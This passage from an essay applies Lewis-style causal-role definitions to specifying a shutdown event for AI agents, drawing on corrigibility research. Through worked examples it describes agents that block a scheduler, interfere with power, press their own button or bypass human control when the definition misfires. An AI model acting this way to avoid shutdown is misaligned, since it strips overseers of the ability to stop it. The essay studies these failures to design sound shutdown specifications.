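# Which claims should define a shutdown event in a causal-role definition

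## What is a causal-role definition, and why use one for shutdown?

A causal-role definition identifies a thing by what causes it and what it causes, and leaves open what it is made of. For example, we could define a fuse as whatever part of a circuit melts when the current is too high and so cuts the current off. This definition fits a strip of zinc or a strand of copper, and it would fit an alloy that nobody has tried yet. Philosophers developed the method in the twentieth century to explain how new terms in a scientific theory get their meaning, and later applied it to terms for mental states.

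The method is also relevant to the design of artificial agents. A designer may need to specify which event counts as shutting the system down, and the specification must still work after the system revises its view of what the world contains. A causal-role definition of this shutdown event would list claims about its causes and effects. Candidates include that someone pressed a button, that the power went off, that the operator meant the system to stop, and that computation ended. These claims are not always true of the same event, so the choice of claims can change which event the definition picks out.

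### The shutdown problem

The problem arises for agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and such an agent takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Almost whatever the function rewards, the agent can get more of it by staying in operation, so it has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a utility function without this incentive. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button. It should gain nothing by preventing a press, and nothing by causing one. Any successors or subsystems it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal objective. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley describes the task as designing a useful agent that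 leaves the button working and under human control.

Utility indifference, an early proposal, adjusts an agent's utility so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing its shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI with ordinary goals would try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong's remedy was to pick a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, arrange for one of its two results to set off the explosives, and correct the AI's utility in the worlds with that result. In each such world, the correction subtracts the average utility of the worlds with the same history and the same result, then adds the average utility of the worlds with the same history and the other result. Both results are then worth the same on average, so the AI has no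 reason to spend effort changing the odds.

Soares and colleagues put a version of this into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, and takes a final action a₂. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The combined function is

- U_N(a₁, o, a₂), if o is not in the set Press;
- U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁), if o is in the set Press.

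The compensation term f(a₁) equals the agent's expected U_N without a press minus its expected U_S with one. If those figures are 80 and 10, then f is 70, and both branches are worth 80. Because f does not depend on the final action, it cannot affect which final action is best. After a press, the agent takes the action that scores highest under U_S, which is to shut down.

Soares and colleagues prove in the same paper that the design fails in two ways. The agent will not give up even the smallest amount of utility to make the machinery it builds obey the button. It can also have reason to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss brings 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. An agent that first builds an arm to press the button on tails expects 10, because the formula calculates expected utility only from cases where the button is not pressed,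 and with the arm in place the coin lands heads in all of those cases.

Both failures lie in how the formula balances its two cases. The definition of shutdown matters earlier, because the whole function switches on whether o belongs to Press, the set of possible observations that indicate a press of the button. The paper takes this set as given and doesn't explain what puts an observation in it. It also takes U_S as given, and the simplest version of the model assumes a predicate that is true of exactly those final actions that amount to a shutdown. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about U_S is unrealistic, and they end by asking what shutting down would mean for a system that has done more than run on one computer. A system on a single machine can save its state to disk and turn off the power. If a system is halfway through putting up a building, it is unclear whether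 it should let go of the heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep parts of itself active for days to take down what it has begun.

This work is all theoretical. Soares and colleagues call their work a toy model and say they do not expect to use these techniques to fit real agents with shutdown buttons. Neither they nor Armstrong describes a working system whose objective contains a written definition of shutdown. Soares and colleagues saw little need for such a definition in the AI systems of 2015, because an operator who found a bug could stop the system and change it at will, and a programmer could easily make a simple agent halt at the press of a button. A definition starts to matter when the agent's objective refers to shutdown and the agent is capable enough to plan around that reference.

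### When the world model changes

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model, its own representation of what exists and what causes what. An objective that refers to items in this model can stop referring to anything when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an example from physics. An agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model may not refer to atoms at all. The goal would then depend on something the model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. It results from ontological change, the replacement of one world model by another that divides the world into different things.

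The same could happen to shutdown. Suppose the old model has a variable called "running", which is true or false of one machine. The new model represents many processes that move between computers, pause, and leave copies behind. It has no "running" variable, and several of its features could arguably count as the replacement.

Press is a set of observations, and de Blanc points out that a goal defined purely on an agent's percepts survives any change of model, since the set of possible percepts stays the same. He still finds this solution unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about changes in its surroundings, and a signal is only a proxy for those, one that the agent may learn to manipulate. The same problem applies to the button. The right signal can arrive when nobody has touched it, and a press can go unregistered if someone has cut the wire. Sensors also wear out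 and people replace them, but de Blanc treats an agent's sensors as fixed and leaves their replacement for others to work out. A designer who cares about the event more than the signal therefore has to refer to things in the world model, and needs a way to preserve that reference when the model changes.

De Blanc's own method uses a function that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a probability distribution over old states, so that the old utility function can score the new states. He had a computer search for the function that made each model, once translated, predict the other's state changes and sensory output as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. The best result of ten runs matched each end with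 the corresponding end and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent would still head for the right-hand end, as intuition suggests it should. But this is a very small example, and de Blanc himself describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

One of his conditions on the translation is that only the structure of the two models should matter, not the labels on their states. This condition is useful well beyond corridors, and a causal-role definition applies much the same idea to a single item rather than to the whole model.

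### Lewis's detective story

The philosopher David Lewis gave the method its best-known illustration. In his *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), a detective gathers the company in the drawing room of a country house and reconstructs a murder. He says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. Years ago, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe. The detective goes on to give many more details like these.

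The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, and the detective does not explain them. They can follow him anyway, because X is whoever did the things that the story ascribes to X, and likewise for Y and Z. Suppose they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what the story ascribes to X, Y and Z respectively, and that no other three people did. They have to conclude that X is Plum. Lewis insists that they deduce this from the facts about Plum and the way the detective introduced the names, rather than adopting it because it makes for a tidier theory.

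Lewis calls the three names T-terms, for "theoretical", and the rest of the vocabulary O-terms. "New terms" and "old terms" are plainer. An old term is any word the listeners understood before the story began, whether or not it stands for something observable. "Attic" and "because" are both old terms.

If no three people did what the detective's story says, or came close to it, the names in it refer to nobody. Lewis is inclined to say the same if two different trios fit the story. He does allow for small errors. If the detective said 11:17 instead of the correct 11:37, the names still refer to the trio that comes nearest to fitting, provided that it is near enough and no other trio comes equally near.

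Lewis thinks scientists identify things in the same way. People learned what light was when they discovered that electromagnetic radiation occupied the role light was known for. This is encouraging for anyone worried about ontological change, because the word "light" kept referring through a large revision of physics.

For shutdown, the specification would introduce a new term, "the shutdown event", and define it as an event with certain causes and effects. When the agent changes its world model, it searches the new model for whatever has those causes and effects, rather than for a variable with the old name. De Blanc's procedure looks for the best available match even if that match is poor, whereas a definition of Lewis's kind allows for the possibility that nothing fits. In a safety specification, finding no match could be useful as a sign that the system should consult its operators before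 it acts on a guess. The method depends on the old terms "button", "operator" and "cause" keeping their meanings, which a large enough change of model may alter.

### From Ramsey to Lewis

Causal-role definitions rest on a device that predates Lewis. In *Theories* (1929), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed replacing a theory's new terms with variables and prefacing the whole theory with "there exist things such that". He compared the theory's separate statements to the sentences of a tale that opens with "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning apart from the tale.

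Rudolf Carnap, a leading figure of logical empiricism, rediscovered Ramsey's device in the 1950s. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (Psillos, 2000) prints a letter in which Carnap admits that he presented the idea as his own at a conference in 1955 and only later found it in his copy of Ramsey's book, underlined in his own hand. Carnap separated a theory's factual claim from the meaning of its new terms. Ramsey's sentence makes the factual claim that some things fit the theory. A second, conditional sentence gives the terms their meaning: if some things do fit, the terms name things that fit. When several sets of things fit, Carnap left open which set the terms name, because he wanted scientists to be free to narrow the meaning later with further postulates.

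Lewis closed that gap in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) by turning a theory into an explicit definition of its own new terms. The terms name the one set of things that fits the theory, and if no set fits, or more than one does, they name nothing. Philosophers still dispute whether this is a proper definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013, revised May 2026) cites George Bealer's 1978 argument that it is not, and a 2026 paper in which David Balcarras grants the point but defends Lewis's approach with qualifications.

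### Platitudes

A detective makes up the story that defines his terms, but everyday words have no such author, so Lewis had to explain where their defining story comes from. For words like "pain" and "belief", he proposed collecting the platitudes, which are the claims about causes and effects that everyone accepts, that everyone knows everyone else accepts, and so on. He conceded that none of our ancestors actually invented these words as terms of a theory. He wrote that this account of their origin is a myth, but a good one if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true.

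The myth is almost literally true of shutdown, since someone does write the specification, and "the shutdown event" is a new term for the system that has to use it. Platitudes are still a sensible place to begin, because operators will rely on their shared idea of what happens when a machine shuts down, and a definition that departs from it will surprise them. But a platitude can be true and still be a poor choice for the definition. Most people who have owned a desktop computer know that the fan goes quiet when the machine shuts down, for example, but few would want an agent to treat a turning fan as proof that no shutdown has taken place.

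A defining clause is a platitude that goes into the definition, and Lewis's method works only after someone has chosen these clauses. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, regards this choice as the chief difficulty with defining terms by theories, because there seems to be no fact about which of a theory's claims belong in the definition. Physicists can often work without settling this, but whoever writes a shutdown specification has to settle it beforehand, because the agent will look for whatever event fits the listed clauses.

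## How does such a definition pick out an event, step by step?

Once someone has chosen the defining clauses, Lewis's method turns them into a definition in a fixed series of steps that require only a little logic.

### The recipe

The first step is to join the clauses with "and" into one sentence, which Lewis calls the postulate and writes as T[t]. Here t is the new term, and T is everything the sentence claims about it. The shutdown definition needs only one new term, so t is short for "the shutdown event". When a theory introduces several new terms together, as the detective did with X, Y and Z, t stands for the ordered list of them.

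*How to Define Theoretical Terms* sets two conditions on the postulate. First, every new term must be a name. This is only a matter of grammar, because a name can stand for a state, a property or a kind of event as easily as for a person. Second, the postulate must be false if a new term names nothing. Some sentences would fail this second condition. For example, "There is no such substance as phlogiston" is true because "phlogiston", chemists' old name for a substance they thought burning bodies gave off, names nothing.

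The next step, due to Ramsey, is to replace the name with a variable, x. The result, T[x], is the realization formula. It is a condition rather than a claim, and anything that meets it is a realizer. The old terms keep their usual meanings, so whether an event is a realizer depends only on the facts.

Lewis builds everything else from this formula. Below, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then" and ↔ means "if and only if".

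- Ramsey sentence: ∃x T[x]. At least one thing fits.
- Carnap sentence: ∃x T[x] → T[t]. If at least one thing fits, then t names a thing that fits.
- Unique-realization sentence: ∃y ∀x (T[x] ↔ x = y). Exactly one thing fits.
- Definition: t = the x such that T[x].

The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are logically equivalent to the postulate. Any conclusion in old terms that follows from the postulate also follows from the Ramsey sentence alone. The Carnap sentence implies nothing in old terms except truths of logic, so a theorist can adopt it as a rule of meaning without risking a mistake about the world.

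A definition of this kind therefore doesn't make the theory true. Papineau gives the example of the word "atom". Suppose its defining clauses are that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that the kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. Defining the word doesn't bring such things into existence, and people had to discover that matter has parts like this. Likewise, a designer who writes a definition of shutdown has no guarantee that the agent's next world model will contain anything that fits it.

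If the model contains one thing that fits, and the agent can tell that nothing else does, the agent can deduce which event t is. By definition, t is the x such that T[x]. According to the model, the x such that T[x] is event e. So t is e. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* gives the example of a machine whose states people first know only by the inputs that cause them and the outputs that follow. Engineers later work out the machine's internal structure and find mechanical states that behave in just this way. They can identify the old states with the mechanical ones, provided that their account is complete enough to rule out a second set that behaves the same. The agent must likewise find an event that fits and rule out every other event, and the second task is often harder because it takes a fairly complete model.

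### One realizer, none or several

If exactly one thing fits the definition, Lewis and Carnap agree that the term names it. They disagree when nothing fits or more than one thing does. In those cases, Lewis holds that the term names nothing.

When nothing fits, the "if" half of Carnap's sentence is false, so the sentence leaves open what the term names. Lewis thinks this is too modest, because the theorist introduced the term on the assumption that something fitted. In his view, we should say that phlogiston does not exist, rather than that it is something we have no hope of identifying.

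When several things fit, Carnap's sentence implies that the term names one of them, but Lewis sees no non-arbitrary way to choose which. He compares such a term to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons, and a term that nothing fits to "the moon of Venus", which names nothing because Venus has none. Both phrases still have a meaning, because we know what they would name if each planet had exactly one moon.

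Lewis's rule that t names nothing when several things realize the theory is incompatible with Carnap's sentence as a rule of meaning. If two things realize the theory, the Ramsey sentence is true, so T[t] follows from Carnap's sentence, and T[t] can be true only if t names something. Anyone who accepted both rules would have to conclude that the theory has at most one realizer, which nobody should be able to learn from rules of meaning alone. Lewis therefore keeps only the part of Carnap's sentence that deals with a single realizer and adds his own rules for the other cases.

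*How to Define Theoretical Terms* treats the disagreement as partly a question about how people use words, and proposes a test. Suppose a theory's audience came to think that two sets of things fit it. Lewis is right about what the theory's terms mean if they would then call the theory false, and Carnap is right if they would call it true. If they couldn't decide, the two accounts are rival proposals for tidying up the language.

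Whoever writes a shutdown specification can stipulate an answer, and has a good reason to side with Lewis, because otherwise the agent itself might do the narrowing of meaning that Carnap left to scientists. Armstrong saw a similar danger in his own design, which requires someone to sort all possible worlds into groups with the same history. He doubted that humans could do the sorting, but thought it potentially dangerous to leave it to an AI that was improving both itself and its view of the world.

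### Four clauses and three events

Take an invented case. An agent runs on a single desktop computer with a shutdown button. A press of the button cuts the power and ends the computation, just as the operator means it to. The designer considers four clauses for the definition of the shutdown event:

- the button clause: a press of the designated button causes the event;
- the power clause: in the event, the processors lose power;
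- the intent clause: the event is among the things the operator meant the press to bring about;
- the cessation clause: in the event, the system's computation ends.

The agent's first world model contains only one way for the computer to stop, and that event fits all four clauses, so it doesn't matter yet which of them the definition uses.

The agent then moves to a data centre and adopts a new world model, in which it consists of many processes on racks of servers. Pressing the button now has two effects, both of which the operator intends. First, the agent stops sending outputs (event c). Then a scheduler, the program that decides which processes run where, ends all of the agent's processes while the racks stay powered (event a). The mains supply can also fail and cut the power without anyone pressing the button (event b).

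| Event | Button | Power | Intent | Cessation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the scheduler ends all processes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| b: the mains supply fails | no | yes | no | yes |
| c: the agent stops its outputs | yes | no | yes | no |

The designer wants the definition to pick out event a. After event c, the processes are still running and could start sending outputs again at any moment. Event b stops them, but nobody asked for it.

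The letters stand for kinds of event, so two presses on different days do not count as two realizers. But it is easy to define more kinds. "The scheduler ends all processes on a Tuesday" also describes a kind of event, and if such kinds counted as candidates, hardly any definition would have a unique realizer. Papineau therefore restricts the candidates to natural properties and kinds, excluding artificial ones. In this example, the candidates are likewise restricted to a, b and c.

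The timing of the agent's search also matters. A planner compares outcomes that haven't happened yet, and it could search for the shutdown event separately in each one. "Whatever ends the computation" would then pick out the scheduler's work in an outcome with only a press, and the power cut in an outcome with only a mains failure. Lewis accepts this variation, since on his account a term names, in each possible world, whatever uniquely fits the theory there. Papineau prefers to let a term keep its actual referent when we talk about other possibilities. In the example, the agent searches once, when it adopts the new model, and uses the result in every outcome it considers.

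The result depends on which clauses the designer has put in:

| Clauses in the definition | Events that fit | What "the shutdown event" names on Lewis's rules |
|---|---|---|
| all four | none | nothing |
| cessation | a and b | nothing |
| button and intent | a and c | nothing |
| button and cessation | a | a |
| power and cessation | b | b |

A designer can make fifteen definitions from four clauses, counting those with a single clause. In this example, six fit no event, four fit two events, three fit only a, and two fit only b. The three that succeed, by fitting only a, all contain the cessation clause together with the button clause, the intent clause or both. None contains the power clause.

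### Too strong, too weak, or wrong

Adding a clause can shorten the list of realizers but never lengthen it. Lewis describes the resulting trade-off in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. A stronger theory is less likely to have several realizers but more likely to have none. With only the cessation clause, a and b both fit. Adding the button clause leaves only a, and adding the power clause as well leaves nothing. Lewis notes that a stronger theory need not actually have fewer realizers. In this world model, for example, the button clause and the intent clause each fit only a and c, so adding one to the other does not shorten the list.

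Papineau explains the same two dangers by assuming that we want to use a theoretical term to state truths. Any positive claim that uses the term implies that exactly one thing fits the definition. If the definition includes too little theory, several things fit, and if it includes too much, nothing does. Either way, every positive claim that uses the term is false.

A definition of shutdown can avoid both dangers and still pick out the wrong event. The definition made of the power and cessation clauses has exactly one realizer, so by Papineau's standard it is neither too weak nor too strong, but it picks out b when the designer wanted a. Operators could use it to state many truths, but they would all be about mains failures. Checking the definition's strength cannot reveal this mistake. The cessation clause alone leaves two candidates, and adding either the button clause or the power clause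 reduces them to one, so the two additions look equally good if we only count realizers.

A definition that picks out b, unlike one with too little theory, cannot be corrected by adding a clause. Event a does not fit the power clause, so the designer has to remove that clause before the definition can pick out a. If the designer instead adds the button clause to the power and cessation clauses, no event fits all three.

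Neither Lewis nor Papineau lists this danger, and it could hardly arise in their examples. If exactly one trio fits the detective's story, there is no other standard by which it could be the wrong one. A designer has such a standard because she wanted a certain kind of event before she wrote any clauses, and her clauses can fail to pick it out. Soares and colleagues discuss the same problem for goals in general. They warn of solutions that meet the letter of a specification but violate its spirit, and cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. One evolved design used its circuit board tracks as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

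### When something nearly fits

Lewis allows for small errors by using the idea of a near-realizer. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* describes this as something that does not fit the theory as it stands but does fit a slightly weakened or corrected version of it. Lewis admitted in 1972 that the notion is hard to analyse, though he thought it easy to understand.

Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, includes an allowance for imperfect fit in the definition itself. "Entropy", for instance, names whatever does the things that thermodynamics ascribes to entropy, "or near enough". Something that plays a role imperfectly can still deserve the name quite well, but only within limits. He rejects, for example, the claim that colours go away when nobody is looking at them.

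Even if no event fits all four clauses, the definition can still pick out a near-realizer, an event that fits a slightly weaker version of it. If the designer drops the power clause, only event a fits. If she drops any other clause instead, nothing fits. So a comes nearest to fitting the full definition, and "the shutdown event" names a if losing one clause in four counts as a slight loss. Following Lewis, we can treat the button, intent and cessation clauses as the theory that really defines the term. The power clause then becomes a further claim about the shutdown event, and it can be false without leaving the term empty.

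This works partly by luck. Of the six definitions that fit nothing, only the one with all four clauses has a single nearest event, if we measure nearness by counting the clauses each event satisfies. With the definition made of the button, power and cessation clauses, for example, events a and b each satisfy two of the three clauses, so under Lewis's rule for ties the term names nothing.

Counting is also a crude measure of nearness. Lewis offers no measure, although he suggests defining mental terms by most of their platitudes instead of all of them. His example of a small mistake is a time that is wrong by twenty minutes. It is less clear that live racks are a small departure from a definition that requires the power to be off, and an engineer about to reach into one would probably not call the departure small.

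The drawback of accepting near-realizers is that the agent will sometimes act on a near fit without consulting its operators. Accepting them also doesn't help the definition made of power and cessation, because event b fits that definition exactly and the agent never needs to look for a near fit.

### What each failure does to the agent

An agent built with utility indifference needs a criterion for switching from its normal utility function, U_N, to the one that rewards shutting down, U_S. Suppose the designer uses the definition to specify the set Press, which contains any observation indicating that the shutdown event is under way.

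In an example with invented numbers, the operator has a 50% chance of pressing the button. U_N assigns 80 units to normal running and 0 to the scheduler ending everything. The agent can block the scheduler in advance, but loses 1 unit by doing so.

If "the shutdown event" names a, the agent has no reason to block the scheduler. Normal running is worth 80, and the compensation term makes the other branch also worth 80, so the agent expects 80 if it leaves the scheduler alone and 79 if it blocks it. This part of the design works, though the flaws described earlier remain.

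With all four clauses and no allowance for near-realizers, the term names nothing and the switch never fires. Lewis uses Dana Scott's system of logic, which lets us treat simple statements about a non-existent thing as false. "The shutdown event is under way" is then false in every outcome, so Press is empty. Soares and colleagues show that when the agent's observation lies outside Press, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N. Every observation now lies outside Press, so the agent always acts this way. Leaving the scheduler alone gives it an even chance of 80 or 0, an average of 40. Blocking the scheduler gives it 79, so it blocks the scheduler.

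If the agent's model contains no shutdown event, the calculation may also break down, because the compensation term includes an average over outcomes in which that event happens, and there are none. Armstrong noticed this problem in his own version. If the AI works out in advance that one of the chance event's two results is impossible, the correction can require it to divide zero by zero. This was one of his reasons for recommending a quantum measurement as the chance event. *Human Control* (2023), a later formal analysis, lists conditions under which utility indifference secures a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. One is that the agent's initial beliefs give some probability to every instruction the human might send. An agent whose model contains no shutdown event fails a similar condition.

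With the cessation clause alone, a and b both fit. If the program follows Lewis, the term names nothing and the agent blocks the scheduler, as before. If it follows Carnap, the term names either a or b, but nothing determines which, so the switch is undefined. When the scheduler begins to end processes, the agent should follow U_S if the term names a, and U_N if it names b. Leaving the scheduler alone is worth 80 on one reading and 40 on the other. The agent's action may then depend on a detail of the code, such as which event the search returned first.

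Programmers have to decide what the code should do with an empty term, one that refers to nothing, and *How to Define Theoretical Terms* reviews several conventions logicians have used for such terms. Under Bertrand Russell's theory, a simple statement about "the moon of Venus" is false. Gottlob Frege and Peter Strawson held that it has no truth value, which is roughly like a program returning an error. Frege and Carnap also considered letting every empty description name some object chosen in advance, much as a program might use a default value. A default is the riskiest of these for shutdown because it may attach the switch to something unrelated to the clauses.

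A designer could avoid the problem of several realizers by writing "a shutdown event" instead of "the shutdown event", so that anything that fits counts. Whether this is safe depends on what else fits. With the cessation clause, mains failures would count along with the scheduler's work, which might be tolerable. But with the button and intent clauses, c would also count, and the agent could treat going silent as a complete shutdown while all its processes kept running.

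With the power and cessation clauses, the switch works, but it responds to b. The agent is indifferent to mains failures, and if the backup batteries warn it that one has begun, it shuts down in an orderly way. But a press of the button now falls under U_N, so the agent again compares 79 with 40 and blocks the scheduler. It also has a new reason to interfere with the power supply, because it could gain by arranging for the mains to fail on tails, just as the agent in the coin-toss example gained by building an arm to press the button on tails.

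The wrong realizer is also the hardest of these failures to notice. A program that counts the events that fit can report a count of zero or two and wait for instructions, but with power and cessation the count is one, as it should be. If the operators test the system by cutting the mains, it passes. They would find the mistake only by trying the button, or by checking whether the agent had settled on the event they had in mind.

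## Which claims about shutdown could be defining clauses?

In the data-centre example, the designer knew from the start that she wanted event a. In a real case, she has to judge a clause by testing it on many different events. A clause can fit events that nobody would call shutdowns, or it can exclude real shutdowns. Excluding real shutdowns is the worse fault, because adding clauses never brings an excluded event back.

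Such judgements depend on what people take a shutdown to be. Decision theorists, safety engineers and legislators have described it in conflicting ways. None of them was writing a definition for an artificial agent to apply, so their wordings are evidence about the concept rather than clauses to adopt unchanged.

### The button clause

The button clause counts an event as a shutdown only if pressing the designated button caused it. This excludes power failures, crashes and programs that stop because they have finished. Utility indifference needs a clause like this because its two cases differ in whether the button has been pressed.

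Formal work on shutdown focuses on the button press and describes little of what follows it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the model from Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*. The agent starts in a state where it can press the button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about the resulting lottery, meaning the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The press therefore determines which of two sets of prospects the agent faces, and the model doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine afterward.

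*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents shutdown as a variable that is 1 if the agent is shut down and 0 if it is not. The agent blocks its shutdown by setting the variable to 0 and causes it by setting the variable to 1. This is enough to study the agent's incentives, but it assumes we already know which events count as a shutdown.

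In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt use separate variables for the human's shutdown request, H, and for whether the system has shut down, S. The agent first makes a decision that may influence H, then decides whether to obey. Keeping H and S separate lets the model describe a request that fails. For example, an agent may have built subagents that don't obey, so it can no longer shut down completely even if it decides to comply. The model also covers a human pulling the plug on a robot, where the request directly causes the shutdown, whatever the robot decides.

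Many events fit the button clause without being shutdowns. Pressing the button may light a lamp, write a line in a log and send an alert to someone's phone. Shutdowns can also happen without a press, since operators can type a command or pull out a cable. Some machines can stop themselves. *Stop Categories*, from the industrial robot maker Universal Robots, describes three kinds of stop that a robot can initiate, depending on the circumstances. The EU's AI Act does not require a button either. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's rule on human oversight, allows a "stop" button "or a similar procedure".

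A designer could widen the clause to cover any command that arrives through an approved channel, but she would then have to specify who approves the channels. The word "designated" in the original clause raises a similar problem. Buttons wear out and may one day be replaced by network messages, and the agent can recognise a replacement only if it knows who has the authority to designate one. However, a forged signal does not satisfy the clause, because the clause refers to the press itself, whereas the set Press in the utility-indifference model contains observations.

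"Causes" is harder to pin down than either "press" or "designated". *Human Control* makes part of the idea exact with its definition of obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 is a shutdown. The "do" means we set the request from outside the model and let everything else follow. A weaker version requires only that a request never occurs without a shutdown. An agent could satisfy the weaker version by preventing anyone from sending a request, but this would not satisfy the version with "do", which concerns what would happen if a request came.

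Even the stronger version does not require the press to cause the shutdown. A system that turns itself off at noon whatever anyone does is obedient by this definition. The designer could add that the shutdown would not have happened without the press. This would exclude the noon shutdown, but also a case where a press stops the system a second before a timer would have. Philosophers have long disputed how to treat such backup causes, so the meaning of "causes" in a specification is open to the same dispute.

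### The intent clause

The intent clause keeps only what the operator intended the press to cause, so it excludes by-products. If a press also corrupts a log file, the corruption can't be the shutdown event because the operator didn't intend it. The clause doesn't exclude event c, because the operator intended the outputs to stop.

A clause requiring the operator to mean the press to stop the system gives different results for different kinds of faulty press. If a cleaner's elbow hits the button, the clause isn't satisfied, because nobody meant anything by the press. It also isn't satisfied if an intruder presses the button, because the intruder meant the system to stop but the operator didn't. If the intruder forces the operator to press it, the clause is satisfied, because she means the press to stop the system, even if only to protect herself. The machine stops in all three cases. Most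 people would call the cleaner's press an accidental shutdown rather than no shutdown at all, so the clause excludes a case that the ordinary concept includes.

Whether a system should stop for an accidental press is a separate question. Some machines do so by design. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines and AI systems, discusses the stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. A needless press can injure riders, but people can also fail to press when they should. In February 2026, a man was caught at the foot of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he later died. An escalator that checked whether each press was intentional would make fewer needless stops but delay the necessary ones.

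The risk grows when the machine treats the press as evidence. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this possibility in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off. The robot is uncertain about the action's utility to the human, and switching off has a utility of 0.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. If the robot acts without waiting, it expects an average of 2. If it waits for a human who always chooses correctly, the human allows the action when it is worth 10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −6, for an average of 5. The robot therefore does better by letting the human control the switch. But if the human chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 5 − 8p on average. When p is greater than 3/8, this is less than 2, and the robot does better by bypassing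 the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result depends on the human being at least somewhat rational and the robot being uncertain what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational.

An agent could use the intent clause as a similar excuse. If it applies the clause separately to each press, it may conclude that the operator pressed by mistake and that no shutdown event is due. The clause is safer if the agent uses it once, to work out what kind of event its operators intend a press to cause, and then responds to every press in the same way. The definition of obedience in *Human Control* also doesn't depend on the reasons for a request. Because "do" sets the request from outside, an obedient agent shuts down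 even if nobody had a good reason to ask. Carey and Everitt put the human's judgement into a separate condition, vigilance, which holds if the human requests shutdown whenever shutting the agent down has a higher expected utility than letting it continue.

The clause also depends on the word "operator", which may apply to several parties. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government's order led to the withdrawal, but only the company intended it to cover everyone. Legal roles don't settle who the operator is either. Under the AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's legal duties, even if the firm that trained the model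 continues to run it. One firm might therefore have the duty to stop an agent while another has the means to do so.

The word "meant" raises a different problem. An operator who presses the button means the system to shut down, but she may never have heard of a scheduler. To recognise event a as what she meant, the agent has to know that ending its processes is a way of shutting down, which is what the definition was supposed to specify. The clause still has some content, because the agent can ask her, or find out whether she is satisfied once the scheduler has finished. But the agent then relies on her understanding of shutdown rather than on a description of it.

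### The power clause

Many people picture a shutdown as a loss of power. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by two members of Congress in July 2026, would require developers to ensure that their systems could be "immediately powered off". The power clause makes loss of power a condition of shutdown. This is attractive in practice because anyone with a meter can check the condition, and it does not depend on what anybody intended.

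Engineers, however, do not treat loss of power as essential to a stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric, which makes such equipment, gives the wording:

- Category 0 is an uncontrolled stop, by cutting power at once to the actuators, the parts that move the machine.
- Category 1 is a controlled stop with the actuators powered until the machine has stopped, followed by removal of the power.
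- Category 2 is a controlled stop with power left available to the actuators.

The Control Design trade magazine article *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three categories for the American standard NFPA 79. The supplier wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* uses the word "shutdown" for all three and describes category 2 as a controlled shutdown without disconnecting the power supply. In this usage, a machine can shut down without losing power, and whether it loses power distinguishes one kind of shutdown from another.

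According to the same glossary, engineers may use category 2 only to change operating mode, not to shut down in the event of danger. This gives some support to the power clause, since a shutdown button on an AI system is partly for dangerous situations. But the standard concerns power to the actuators, whereas the power clause concerns power to the processors. A category 0 stop can cut power to a robot's arm while the computer that controls it keeps running. The danger comes from movement, and the actuators cannot move the arm without power.

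The power clause excludes event a, which is a common kind of shutdown. A cloud company can end one customer's processes on a machine that keeps serving other customers. Cutting the power would stop everyone's work, so the clause also requires deciding which processors belong to the system.

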